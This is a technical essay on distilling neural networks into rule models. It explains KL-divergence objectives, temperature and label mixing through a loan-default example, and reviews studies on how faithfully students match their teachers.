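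Tishby and colleagues looked for the shortest code for $X$ that keeps a given amount of information about $Y$. They didn't choose a measure of error in advance, and the KL divergence emerged from the solution. This is a good argument for using it to compress a network's behaviour. However, their method penalises the information that the code carries about $X$, whereas the penalty on a rule model grows with the number of predicates. Their method also allows groups of inputs that no short rule could describe.

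### An example with two features

Suppose feature $a$ is 1 if a loan applicant missed a payment and feature $b$ is 1 if the applicant's income is low. The four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common, and the teacher's default probabilities for them are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95. The table gives the best output for each set of cells.

| Features tested | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Information kept (nats) | Remaining KL (nats) | Agreement |
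|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.333 | 50% |
| $b$ | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.021 | 0.312 | 50% |
| $a$ | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.282 | 0.051 | 100% |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.333 | 0 | 100% |

Testing $a$ alone keeps 85% of the information and always gives the teacher's top class, so agreement does not reflect the loss of the remaining 0.051 nats. Almost all of this loss comes from the applicants who missed a payment, whose average KL is 0.097 nats, compared with 0.005 for the others. For applicant 10, the teacher gives a probability of 0.60, but the rule gives 0.775. If the lender rejects applicants above 0.7 and reviews those between 0.4 and 0.7, it would review this applicant based on the teacher's output but reject them based on the rule's.

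How much a predicate helps depends on which others the model already has. Adding $b$ on its own reduces the KL divergence by only 0.021 nats, but adding it to a model that already tests $a$ reduces the divergence by 0.051 nats. Ranking predicates one at a time can therefore underrate those that matter mainly in combination.

Testing $a$ gives the best division of these four applicants into two cells. The next best puts applicant 11 alone in a cell and leaves 0.123 nats. For larger problems, Banerjee and colleagues describe a clustering algorithm that works like k-means. It assigns each soft label to the nearest group average, recomputes the averages and repeats until nothing changes. Its groups need no readable description, so comparing them with a rule model that has the same number of cells shows roughly how much fidelity is lost by using rules. The comparison is rough because the algorithm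 can stop at a grouping that isn't the best.

KL also weighs a given difference in probability more heavily near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. If two inputs with teacher probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11 share a cell, the loss is 0.026 nats, compared with 0.005 for probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. For two classes and small differences, the loss is roughly the variance of the teacher's probabilities divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This follows from the curvature $1/(p(1-p))$ that *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) gives for the two-class KL divergence. The objective therefore favours predicates that separate "very unlikely" from "unlikely" over predicates that separate equally distant probabilities near 50%.

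### When rules add their votes

The identity holds only if the model can give each cell any distribution. Rule lists and ordinary decision trees meet this condition, but a rule set that sums the scores of its rules usually does not. Ten such rules create up to 1,024 cells, one for each combination of rules that hold, but with two classes, training sets only eleven numbers, a score for each rule and a constant.

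The formula for a single cell shows what this restriction costs. If cell $r$ has average soft label $\bar p_r$ but the summed votes give $q_r$, the total loss is

$$I(X;Y|R) + \sum_r P(r)\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_r\,\|\,q_r)$$

In the lending example, suppose one rule tests $a$, another tests $b$, and each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of default. The two rules distinguish all four applicants, so the first term is zero. But the model has only three adjustable numbers, a baseline and one amount per rule, so it cannot reproduce the four probabilities exactly unless they fit the additive pattern. The best fit gives probabilities of 0.021, 0.129, 0.629 and 0.921, which leaves a loss of 0.007 nats. A third rule, "$a$ AND $b$", would remove this loss.

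This imperfect fit still preserves some of the teacher's averages. Among applicants who missed a payment, the student's mean probability is (0.629 + 0.921)/2 = 0.775, the same as the teacher's. When the forward KL is at its minimum, the two means match over the inputs covered by any crisp rule whose score can vary freely. If they differed, changing that rule's score would reduce the loss.

Uncertainty follows a similar law. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, consider students that end in a softmax and have reached an optimum of the forward KL. They prove that

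$$\text{student's mean entropy} = \text{teacher's mean entropy} + \text{remaining KL}$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. At an optimum, the student's mean entropy equals the teacher's mean entropy plus the mean KL divergence between them. This is because multiplying all the student's scores by a common factor very close to 1 cannot change the loss to first order at an optimum. In the lending example, the teacher's mean entropy is 0.349 nats. The student that tests only $a$ has a mean entropy of 0.349 + 0.051 = 0.400 nats, and the one with two added votes has 0.349 + 0.007 = 0.356 nats.

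A rule model that fits imperfectly is therefore less certain than its teacher on average, by exactly the remaining loss. It can still be more certain about particular inputs, such as applicant 10.

The equation also offers an easy check on training. If the student's mean entropy differs from its average cross-entropy with the teacher, training stopped early, a later conversion changed the rules, or the student's form does not let its scores grow and shrink freely. DeRAN's scores must stay between 0 and 1, so the equation may not hold for it. Zucchet and Linderman tested the relationship on OLMo 2, a family of language models, and found that it held closely on the data each model was last trained on.

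### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution and leads to a different compromise. The best output for a cell is then the normalised geometric mean of the soft labels:

$$q_i \propto \prod_x p_x(i)^{w_x}$$

*Minimization Problems on Strictly Convex Divergences* (Nishiyama, 2020) derives both kinds of mean for pairs of distributions, and *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications* (2025) gives them for any number of distributions over a finite set of classes. With two classes, taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the log-odds. Applicants 10 and 11 have log-odds of 0.405 and 2.944, which average to 1.675, or a probability of 0.842. Forward KL gives 0.775 for the same cell.

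The difference matters if someone adds up the probabilities. For these two applicants, the teacher's outputs add up to 1.55 expected defaults. The forward student also gives 1.55, but the reverse student gives 1.68. Forward KL is therefore safer for auditing how much risk the network assigns to a group.

The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference when the soft labels are similar. For example, applicants 00 and 01 get 0.075 from forward KL and 0.071 from reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman show more generally that the two directions give nearly the same gradient when the student is close to the teacher.

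People often describe forward KL as "mode-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking". *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that the first penalises a student for giving low probability to an output that the teacher favours, while the second penalises it for giving probability to outputs that the teacher considers unlikely. This suggests that a reverse student will be more certain than its teacher, but that is only true up to a point:

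| Student | Mean entropy, forward KL | Mean entropy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| tests $a$ only | 0.400 | 0.346 |
| tests $b$ only | 0.661 | 0.601 |

The teacher's mean entropy is 0.349. The student trained with reverse KL is slightly more certain than the teacher when the rules separate the inputs well, but much less certain when the rules separate them badly. Zucchet and Linderman saw the same reversal in simulations. As they gave a small softmax model more contexts to fit, reverse KL first lowered the model's entropy below the teacher's and then raised it above.

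### Rules that give a probability of 1

The simplest crisp rule names a class without a probability, as in "IF missed a payment THEN default". If we read this as a default probability of 1, the forward KL is infinite. The teacher gives applicant 10 a 0.40 chance of repaying, so the sum contains 0.40 × ln(0.40/0), and one such input makes the average infinite. A softmax teacher never outputs an exact zero, so the same happens with any rule that outputs one.

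*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) notes that reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the student gives some probability to a class that the teacher gives none. A softmax teacher gives every class some probability, so the crisp rule has a finite reverse loss of 0.51 nats for applicant 10 and 0.05 for applicant 11.

DeRAN's printed table names an action in each branch, which makes its forward KL infinite if each action counts as certain. The most direct remedy is to replace each action with probabilities, which one could get by running the transfer set through the table and averaging the teacher's soft labels in each branch. The most probable action may then differ from the printed one in some branches.

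Another remedy is to set a floor for the student's probabilities, but the loss then depends on an arbitrary number. The rule's loss for applicant 10 is 1.18 nats with a floor of 0.01 and 2.09 nats with a floor of 0.001.

Other measures stay finite by design:

- Skew KL mixes a little of the teacher's distribution into the student's before comparing them. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses a share of 0.1, which caps the loss at ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The crisp rule's loss for applicant 10 is 0.64.
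- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For applicant 10 it is 0.16.
- Squared Hellinger divergence compares the square roots of the probabilities. It is also symmetric, and *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* places it midway between the two directions of KL.

The drawback of these three measures is that the remaining loss is no longer simply the information that the rules discard. Banerjee and colleagues point out that, among smooth measures, only Bregman divergences always make the average the best output, and none of the three is a Bregman divergence.

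### Temperature

As in DeRAN, which writes the temperature $T$ as κ, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to a student's score is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. At high temperatures both distributions become nearly flat, so $q_i - p_i$ also shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, and the slope shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$.

The student that tests only $a$ gives applicant 11 a default probability of 0.775, while the teacher gives 0.95. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's default score is −0.175 at $T = 1$ and −0.0042 at $T = 10$, about 40 times smaller. Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the distillation loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with a loss on the true labels. Otherwise, raising the temperature would also give the true labels most of the influence on training.

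The high-temperature limit has a simple form. When $z/T$ is small, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. Let $z_i$ be the student's scores, $v_i$ the teacher's and $N$ the number of classes, and shift both sets of scores so that each sums to zero for every input. Hinton and colleagues show that

$$\frac{q_i - p_i}{T} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

This is the slope of a squared difference between scores, up to a constant factor. Distillation at a very high temperature therefore matches the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

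For a rule model, this changes the output of each cell. The best score for a cell becomes the average of the teacher's scores, and with two classes this is an average of log-odds, as in reverse KL. Hinton and colleagues run the finished student at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature they used in training. In the cell that contains applicants 10 and 11, the student would then give these probabilities:

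| Training temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability at $T = 1$ | 0.775 | 0.821 | 0.837 | 0.842 |

Only training at $T = 1$ preserves the teacher's average probability. Someone who distils at a higher temperature and wants to read the rules' probabilities should recompute them by averaging the teacher's $T = 1$ soft labels in each cell.

High temperatures are more useful when there are many classes. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is almost certain that an image shows a 2, but assigns a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. For another image of a 2, these two probabilities may be reversed. Their ratio is informative, but at $T = 1$ it hardly affects the loss. If the student swapped the two probabilities, the divergence would be only about 0.000007 nats. At $T = 20$, the probabilities of 3 and 7 rise to about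 0.50 and 0.35 times that of 2, so swapping them would affect the loss much more.

A small student may be unable to use all this detail. Hinton and colleagues found that temperatures of 2.5 to 4 worked best for a network with 30 units in each hidden layer, whereas networks with at least 300 did about equally well at any temperature above 8. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) describes temperature as a way to allocate the student's capacity. A moderate temperature concentrates capacity on the teacher's leading classes, while a very high one gives every class equal weight. Moderate temperatures may also suit a short rule list, since its capacity is limited, but this evidence comes from neural students.

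### Mixing in true labels

A loss that combines the teacher's soft labels with true labels has a simple effect on a cell. With a weight α on the teacher and 1 − α on the truth, both at temperature 1, the best output is

$$\alpha\,\bar p + (1-\alpha)\,\bar y$$

where $\bar y$ contains the true class frequencies in the cell. Suppose that 65% of the applicants who missed a payment really default. With equal weights, the rule gives (0.775 + 0.65)/2 = 0.71, which matches neither the teacher nor the actual default rate.

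The mixture can also change which rules the student learns. The information identity still holds, but $Y$ now comes from the teacher with probability α and from the true labels otherwise. A predicate can therefore enter the rules because it helps predict the true labels, even if the teacher does not use it. This may be welcome if the rules will replace the network, but an auditor who found the predicate there might wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. Stanton and colleagues left true labels out of their main experiments because the labels would have confounded their measurement of how well students copied their teachers.

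The two targets conflict most when the teacher is unsure. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) measured this in language models in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, weighting the two targets equally. On the factual questions where the teacher's entropy was highest, the push towards the correct next word was about half as strong as in training without a teacher. The teacher gave the correct word little probability, so its half of the loss added almost nothing to that push.

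He et al. responded by using the teacher as the target only where its entropy was low, and the true text elsewhere. This preserved most of the gains in reasoning with little loss of factual recall. It would be a poor choice for an audit, because the student would no longer copy the teacher where the teacher was uncertain.

A reward for good performance can pull a student away from its teacher in the same way. In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions with a reward for good answers and a forward KL term towards a frozen teacher. Copying the teacher helped early on but later held the student back. Runs that dropped the teacher partway through eventually scored higher than a run that kept it.

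### What never enters the loss

A cell's average keeps the teacher's typical confidence for that group of inputs. With several classes, it also keeps some information about which classes the teacher treats as similar there. It loses the differences between inputs in the same cell, and rare inputs have little influence on it. The loss doesn't cover inputs outside the transfer set or the computation that produced the soft labels.

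Suppose the transfer set contains no applicants of type 10. A rule that gives 0.95 to everyone who missed a payment then matches the teacher on every applicant it covers, and $b$ seems almost useless. When an applicant of type 10 arrives, the teacher gives 0.60 and the KL divergence is 0.556 nats. Stanton and colleagues call this an identifiability problem because the transfer set is not enough to distinguish a student that matches the teacher everywhere from one that matches it only on that set.

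Neural students sometimes fill such gaps surprisingly well. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits. The student made only 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, mainly because its score for "3" was too low. After they raised that score by a constant, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. The soft labels for other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like, and the student could combine it across features.

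A short rule list can make fewer distinctions between inputs. If the threes fall into a cell that contains mostly eights in the transfer set, they all receive the cell's average soft label, which comes mostly from the eights. Raising the score for "3" would either leave the whole cell classified as "8" or change all of it to "3".

The loss doesn't capture the network's internal computation because it depends on the teacher only through its soft labels. If two networks give the same soft labels on the transfer set, any given rule model has the same loss against both, even if the networks compute those labels in completely different ways.

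### Copied mistakes

The teacher's errors enter the loss as targets. If only 30% of type 10 applicants default, a rule model that tests both features will still give them the teacher's probability of 0.60.

The same applies to irrelevant cues that affect the teacher's output. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, analyse this by imagining several versions of each input that differ only in details that should not matter, such as paraphrases of a sentence. They write the teacher's output for version $e$ as $\pi + s_e$, where $\pi$ is its average over all versions and $s_e$ is the deviation. At temperature 1, the slope of the forward KL with respect to the student's scores is then

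$$q - p = (q - \pi) - s_e$$

The gradient splits exactly into two parts because it is linear in the teacher's probabilities. One part moves the student towards the stable output and the other towards the deviation. Ordinary distillation uses both.

What a rule model learns from the deviation depends on its predicates and on the transfer set. Suppose the teacher's 0.60 for applicant 10 is an average of 0.70 for paper applications and 0.50 for online ones, although the form of the application is unrelated to default. If the transfer set contains both forms equally and the rules cannot test for them, the deviations cancel and the rule gives 0.60. If it contains only paper applications, the rule gives 0.70. If the rules can test the form, doing so reduces the loss for these applicants by 0.021 nats, so the predicate will appear in the model if its complexity penalty is small enough. This would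 help an auditor by exposing a flaw in the network, but if the rule model replaced the network, the predicate would carry the flaw into future decisions.

Kannangara and Dutta wanted robust students, so they gave less weight to examples on which the teacher's output varied between paraphrases. On language tasks with data unlike the training data, their method beat the other distillation methods in 15 of 16 comparisons, but most of the benefit seems to have come from adding the paraphrases to the transfer set. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial word patterns, one student scored 52.3% with ordinary distillation, 61.0% with the paraphrases and 61.5% with the weights as well. On questions similar to the training data, adding the paraphrases lowered the same kind of student's F1 score from 70.6 to about 51, with or without the weights.

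The weighting also misses any error that stays the same across versions. Kannangara and Dutta assume the deviations average to zero, so a consistent bias counts as part of the stable output $\pi$. If a network overstated the risk of applicants from one district however they applied, the method would treat those outputs as reliable and give them full weight.

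## Fidelity: agreement with the network, and on which inputs

Reports on distilled rule models often give a single percentage for how well the rules match the network, but that number depends on the measure and the test inputs. Some of the agreement would often exist even without distillation, because any two good models of the same task give many of the same answers.

### Three measures

Take $n$ test inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with true classes $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. As before, $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's.

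$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max p(x_i) = \arg\max q(x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{average KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,q(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max q(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Agreement and average KL compare the student with the teacher and need no true labels. Accuracy ignores the teacher.

Any of the three can look good while another looks bad. Suppose the test set has five loan applicants, of whom the first two default and the other three repay. The table gives the default probabilities from a teacher and three possible students:

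| Model | Default probabilities | Agreement | Average KL (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.95, 0.95, 0.52, 0.05, 0.05 | – | – | 80% |
| Student A | 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.001, 0.001 | 100% | 0.643 | 80% |
| Student B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.48, 0.05, 0.05 | 80% | 0.0006 | 100% |
| Student C | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 60% | 0.708 | 80% |

Student A always picks the teacher's class but is almost certain about the third applicant, on whom the teacher is nearly undecided. Student B copies the teacher almost perfectly, but its one small deviation moves a probability across 0.5, which lowers agreement to 80% and happens to correct the teacher's only mistake. Student C is as accurate as the teacher but makes a different mistake.

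Accuracy does set limits on agreement. If the teacher's accuracy is $a_T$ and the student's is $a_S$, then

$$a_T + a_S - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a_T - a_S|$$

The lower limit holds because both models must be right on at least that share of inputs. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, although all three were trained independently.

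*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes a similar distinction for compressed language models. It uses accuracy to measure capability, and KL divergence and "flips" to measure distance from the original model. A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the two kinds of flip are equally common, accuracy stays the same however many answers change. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so they can understate disagreement when there are more than two classes.

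### What a low KL divergence guarantees

A low average KL limits how often the student can contradict the teacher on inputs where the teacher has a clear favourite. Let $a$ be the teacher's top class for an input, and let $m$ be its margin, the gap in probability between $a$ and the runner-up. Suppose the student's top class is some other class $c$. Then $p_a - p_c \ge m$ and $q_c \ge q_a$, so

$$|p_a - q_a| + |p_c - q_c| \;\ge\; (p_a - p_c) + (q_c - q_a) \;\ge\; m$$

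The two distributions therefore differ by at least $m$ in total. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, relates this total difference to the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i |p_i - q_i|\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m^2}{2}$$

KL is never negative, so a good match elsewhere cannot cancel this loss. If a share $d$ of the inputs are disagreements with a margin of at least $m$, the average KL is at least $d\,m^2/2$. Turned round, this gives

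$$d \;\le\; \frac{2 \times \text{average KL}}{m^2}$$

An average KL of 0.01 nats therefore allows at most 8% of inputs to be disagreements with a margin of 0.5 or more. The table gives the limit for other values:

| Average KL (nats) | Margin at least 0.2 | Margin at least 0.5 | Margin at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | no limit | 40% | 12% |
| 0.20 | no limit | no limit | 49% |

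The bound is nearly tight at moderate margins. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the student disagrees once its probability for the first class falls just below 0.5. The KL divergence there is 0.131 nats, compared with the bound's 0.125.

The bound does not limit disagreements on close calls, as Student B shows. A count of disagreements is therefore more informative when reported with the teacher's margin for each one. A lender may not mind if the rules and the network differ on an applicant the network scores at 0.52, but would want to know about one it scores at 0.95.

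The bound describes the worst case. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures the typical case across nine families of compression methods. The share of changed answers roughly equaled the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) and followed a power law in the KL divergence. This pattern may not hold for rule models, because a compressed model starts as a near-copy of the original, while a rule model's errors affect whole cells at a time.

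### What agreement leaves open

Agreement does not guarantee a low KL divergence, however. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.51 and the student gives it 0.99, they predict the same class, but the KL divergence is 1.57 nats. The divergence grows without limit as the student's probability approaches 1.

A rule list can avoid the extreme cases if each cell outputs the average of the teacher's soft labels for the inputs in that cell. If the list also always agrees with the teacher, then with two classes its average KL on those inputs cannot exceed ln(5/4), or 0.223 nats. The worst case is a cell where the teacher gives one class a probability of 1 on three-fifths of the inputs and 0.5 on the rest. This is still a large loss of detail for a model with perfect agreement, and even the two-feature lending example lost 0.051 nats this way.

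A low agreement rate can also exaggerate how much the student differs from the network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a decision tree with 100 leaves chose the same top action as the network controller in 78.3% of test states, but agreement was 99.9% on a looser criterion that considers the top three actions. Most of the tree's errors were therefore probably actions that the controller also ranked highly, although a ranking does not show how close the scores were. A random forest with 190,628 nodes did worse on both measures, at 63.3% and 93.8%, so a larger student does not always match the network more closely.

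When one class is much more common than the others, agreement can be high by chance. If a network approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with it 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Here $A$ is the observed agreement, and $A_0$ is the agreement expected if the two models assigned classes independently, each at its own rates. The "approve everyone" rule has a kappa of zero. A student that also approves 95% of applicants and agrees with the network on 97% has a kappa of 0.68. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* accepts a rule as a surrogate only if it has an average kappa of at least 0.8, a correlation of at least 0.85 between its probabilities and the model's, and an accuracy gap of at most 3 points.

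A language-model agent may sample its action from its output distribution, so it can act differently when run twice on the same input, and a log records only one of the actions it could have taken. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the student's score with the score the teacher gets when it runs again on the same input. Suppose the teacher chooses one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Two runs match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a student that always picks the likelier action matches a recorded run 70% of the time. A score of 70% would be excellent here, but poor for a deterministic teacher. Comparing the student's score with the repeated teacher's is fair only if both see the same information.

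### Students that had room to match

A rule model may agree poorly with a network because rules cannot express what the network does. Stanton and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation for neural network students by giving them the same architecture as their teachers. The teacher's weights would then reproduce the teacher exactly, so any mismatch must come from the transfer set or the training.

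Distillation worked well on an easy task. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits. The students learned from its outputs on 60,000 digit images and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the students agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test cases.

The result was different for ResNet-56, a much deeper image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding synthetic images to the transfer set raised test agreement, but it stayed below 80% even with 50,000 of them. The student's accuracy fell as its agreement rose, because it started out more accurate than its teacher. Matching the teacher on the transfer set also became harder, and agreement there was only 95% with 50,000 synthetic images.

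Stanton and colleagues then tried to improve the transfer set in other ways, using an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. Blending pairs of images (Mixup) gave the best test agreement, 86%, compared with 84.5% for simple flips and crops at the same temperature of 4. Random noise and unrelated images gave lower agreement and accuracy than ordinary training. Distilling on images the teacher had never seen raised agreement slightly, to about 85% at best.

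To find out whether training was the obstacle, they took a smaller network, ResNet-20, and measured agreement on the training images. It was 79.0% after 300 epochs (passes through the data) and 83.3% after 5,000. A different optimiser, Adam, did worse. They then started the student at a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

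Gradient descent found the perfect solution only when it started close to it. The student reached nearly 100% agreement when λ was 0.375 or more, but training ended in a poor solution when λ was 0.25 or less. Starting from the teacher's initial weights gave 77.1% test agreement, no better than the 77.2% from a random start.

A rule model cannot start training near the teacher's weights. If a gradient-trained rule model agrees poorly with its teacher, there may be no short rule list that fits, or training may have failed to find one. Running the same method on a teacher that is itself a known rule list can help distinguish these cases. If the method cannot recover those rules, its poor agreement with the network is weak evidence that no short rule list fits the network.

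The mismatch also appeared on datasets other than CIFAR-100. With a single network as teacher, students agreed with it on 86.5% of test cases for film reviews and 85.5% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The average KL on ImageNet was 0.217 nats. At that value, the margin bound allows disagreements with a margin of 0.9 or more on up to 54% of inputs, while the actual disagreement rate over all margins was 14.5%. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for students like these, though it is useful for very close copies.

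### How much of the agreement comes from the teacher

Stanton and colleagues also controlled for agreement that would have arisen anyway. They trained a second, independent teacher, distilled a student from it in the same way, and measured how closely this student agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as closely as the first teacher's own student did. Much of the measured agreement therefore came from learning the same task.

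Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, built a larger study around such controls, with more than 4,000 trained networks. One control was a network that had the teacher's architecture and starting weights but learned from true labels, seeing the data in a different order. Another used the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's soft labels with equal probabilities for every class. The table gives the share of test inputs on which each network disagreed with the teacher, for one teacher per task:

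| Task | Trained on labels | Uniform soft labels (best setting) | Distilled (90% weight on teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| The same photographs, teacher trained on distorted copies | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| City sounds | 19.2% | 18.7% | 18.0% |

On house numbers, a student trained on uniform soft labels came as close to the teacher as one trained on the teacher's own outputs. Almost all of the 95.8% agreement could be reached without the teacher, so the figure is weak evidence that the student copied it.

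The two rows for photographs suggest a reason. The first teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with high confidence, so its soft labels on those images were almost identical to the true labels. The teacher trained on distorted copies classified only 84% of its training images correctly, and with that teacher distillation removed about a third of the disagreement. A transfer set needs inputs on which the teacher is unsure or wrong if we want to distinguish copying the teacher from ordinary learning from the true labels.

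Distilled students also copied the teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers. With the second kind of teacher for photographs, agreement on inputs that the teacher got wrong rose by about 12 percentage points over the best control, far more than it rose on inputs the teacher got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem. Some imbalance is expected, because label-trained networks already match the teacher where both are right, so agreement there has less room to rise. For an audit, extra shared mistakes are the most convincing sign of copying, since training on correct labels does not push a student towards the teacher's particular errors.

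In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that the teacher mattered more when the student had little data. They trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and the other on true labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the label-trained student reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled student scored 25.5 points higher. Label smoothing, which mixes true labels with uniform ones much as Mason-Williams and colleagues' control does, added only 0.4 points. With all the data, distillation added 2.1 points and smoothing added 0.5. Across dataset sizes, accuracy gains were larger when the distilled student agreed with the teacher more than the label-trained student did, although agreement never reached 100%.

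The two studies differ mainly in how much the student could learn without the teacher's soft labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave students the teacher's full training data, which left little for the soft labels to add. A rule model fitted to a few hundred records may be closer to the situation Lanzillotta and colleagues studied.

For language models, the link between copying the teacher and performing well looks weaker still. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 10.4%. Yet across six mathematics test sets, the rank correlation between student performance and agreement with the teacher's final answers was never positive. It was clearly negative on two sets,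 at −0.63 and −0.37, and not statistically significant on the other four.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of student and teacher with BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases. BLEU scores had near-zero or weakly negative correlations with performance. A student that followed the teacher's steps in different words could still score low. The correlations are also hard to interpret because both the benefit of distillation and agreement with the teacher varied with the student's size. The teacher's outputs clearly mattered, though, since adding heavy noise to them reduced one student's mathematics score from 55.9% to 5.9%.

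### Logic-gate students that beat their teachers

In November 2026, Suh and Jha trained logic-gate students that show why accuracy gains cannot substitute for fidelity. In these networks, a first layer compares numerical inputs with thresholds, middle layers combine pairs of true-or-false values, and a final layer counts votes for each class. Training uses gradient descent and alternates between adjusting the thresholds and gate types with the wiring fixed, and adjusting the wiring with the gates fixed.

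Before freezing the teacher, Suh and Jha increased its size until it beat the undistilled logic network on validation data. Two of their four variants use the distillation loss in both phases. One searches for the temperature and the weight on the teacher together with the student's architecture, and the other tries 25 combinations on a fixed architecture. The remaining two use the loss in only one phase.

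The headline results, such as the gain of 15.55 points on the liver-disease data, are for the best variant on each dataset. Averaging the published scores over all 20 datasets gives a more modest picture:

| Variant | Mean change in balanced accuracy (points) | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|
| Joint search | +0.2 | 10 |
| 25 combinations, fixed architecture | +0.9 | 11 |
| Distillation in the gate phase only | −0.6 | 9 |
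| Distillation in the wiring phase only | 0.0 | 11 |
| Best of the four on each dataset | +2.9 | 17 |

(Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class, so that rare classes count equally.)

Almost all of the 2.9 points comes from picking a winner on each dataset. If four equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will beat their average by about 3 points. The baseline was the best of four random seeds, but the distilled models had more attempts because three of the variants had four seeds each. On the liver data, the other three variants gained between 0.5 and 4.6 points. Some datasets may really suit a particular variant, but showing this would require choosing the variant on validation data and then testing it once.

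On the eye-movement and heart-disease datasets, the best students beat their teachers by 2.0 and 2.8 points, so they cannot be exact copies. The 2.8-point gap means that the heart-disease student differs from its teacher on at least 2.8% of cases, if the classes count equally, but the two could still agree on about 97%. Suh and Jha suggest that the soft labels acted partly as a regulariser. They do not report agreement, and their loss includes the true labels, so we cannot tell from the results how closely any student matched its teacher.

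Under some conditions, a student's improvement on its teacher is tied directly to its failure to copy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, study students that minimise the reverse KL to a teacher. They assume that averaging the outputs of two possible students always gives another possible student, and that one possible student gives the true probabilities $g$. Then, averaging over inputs,

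$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The student is closer to the truth than the teacher is, by at least the divergence between student and teacher.

A fixed set of rule cells with free outputs meets the averaging condition. Suppose one cell holds two equally common kinds of applicant, both with a true default rate of 0.70, and the teacher predicts 0.60 for one and 0.80 for the other. The best reverse-KL output for the cell is 0.710. The teacher's average divergence from the truth is 0.0249 nats and the student's is 0.0002. The improvement, about 0.0246 nats, equals the student's divergence from the teacher. The rule is better because it ignores a false distinction in the teacher's outputs. If the two kinds of applicant had different true default rates, the second assumption would fail, and ignoring the distinction could make the rule worse than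 the teacher.

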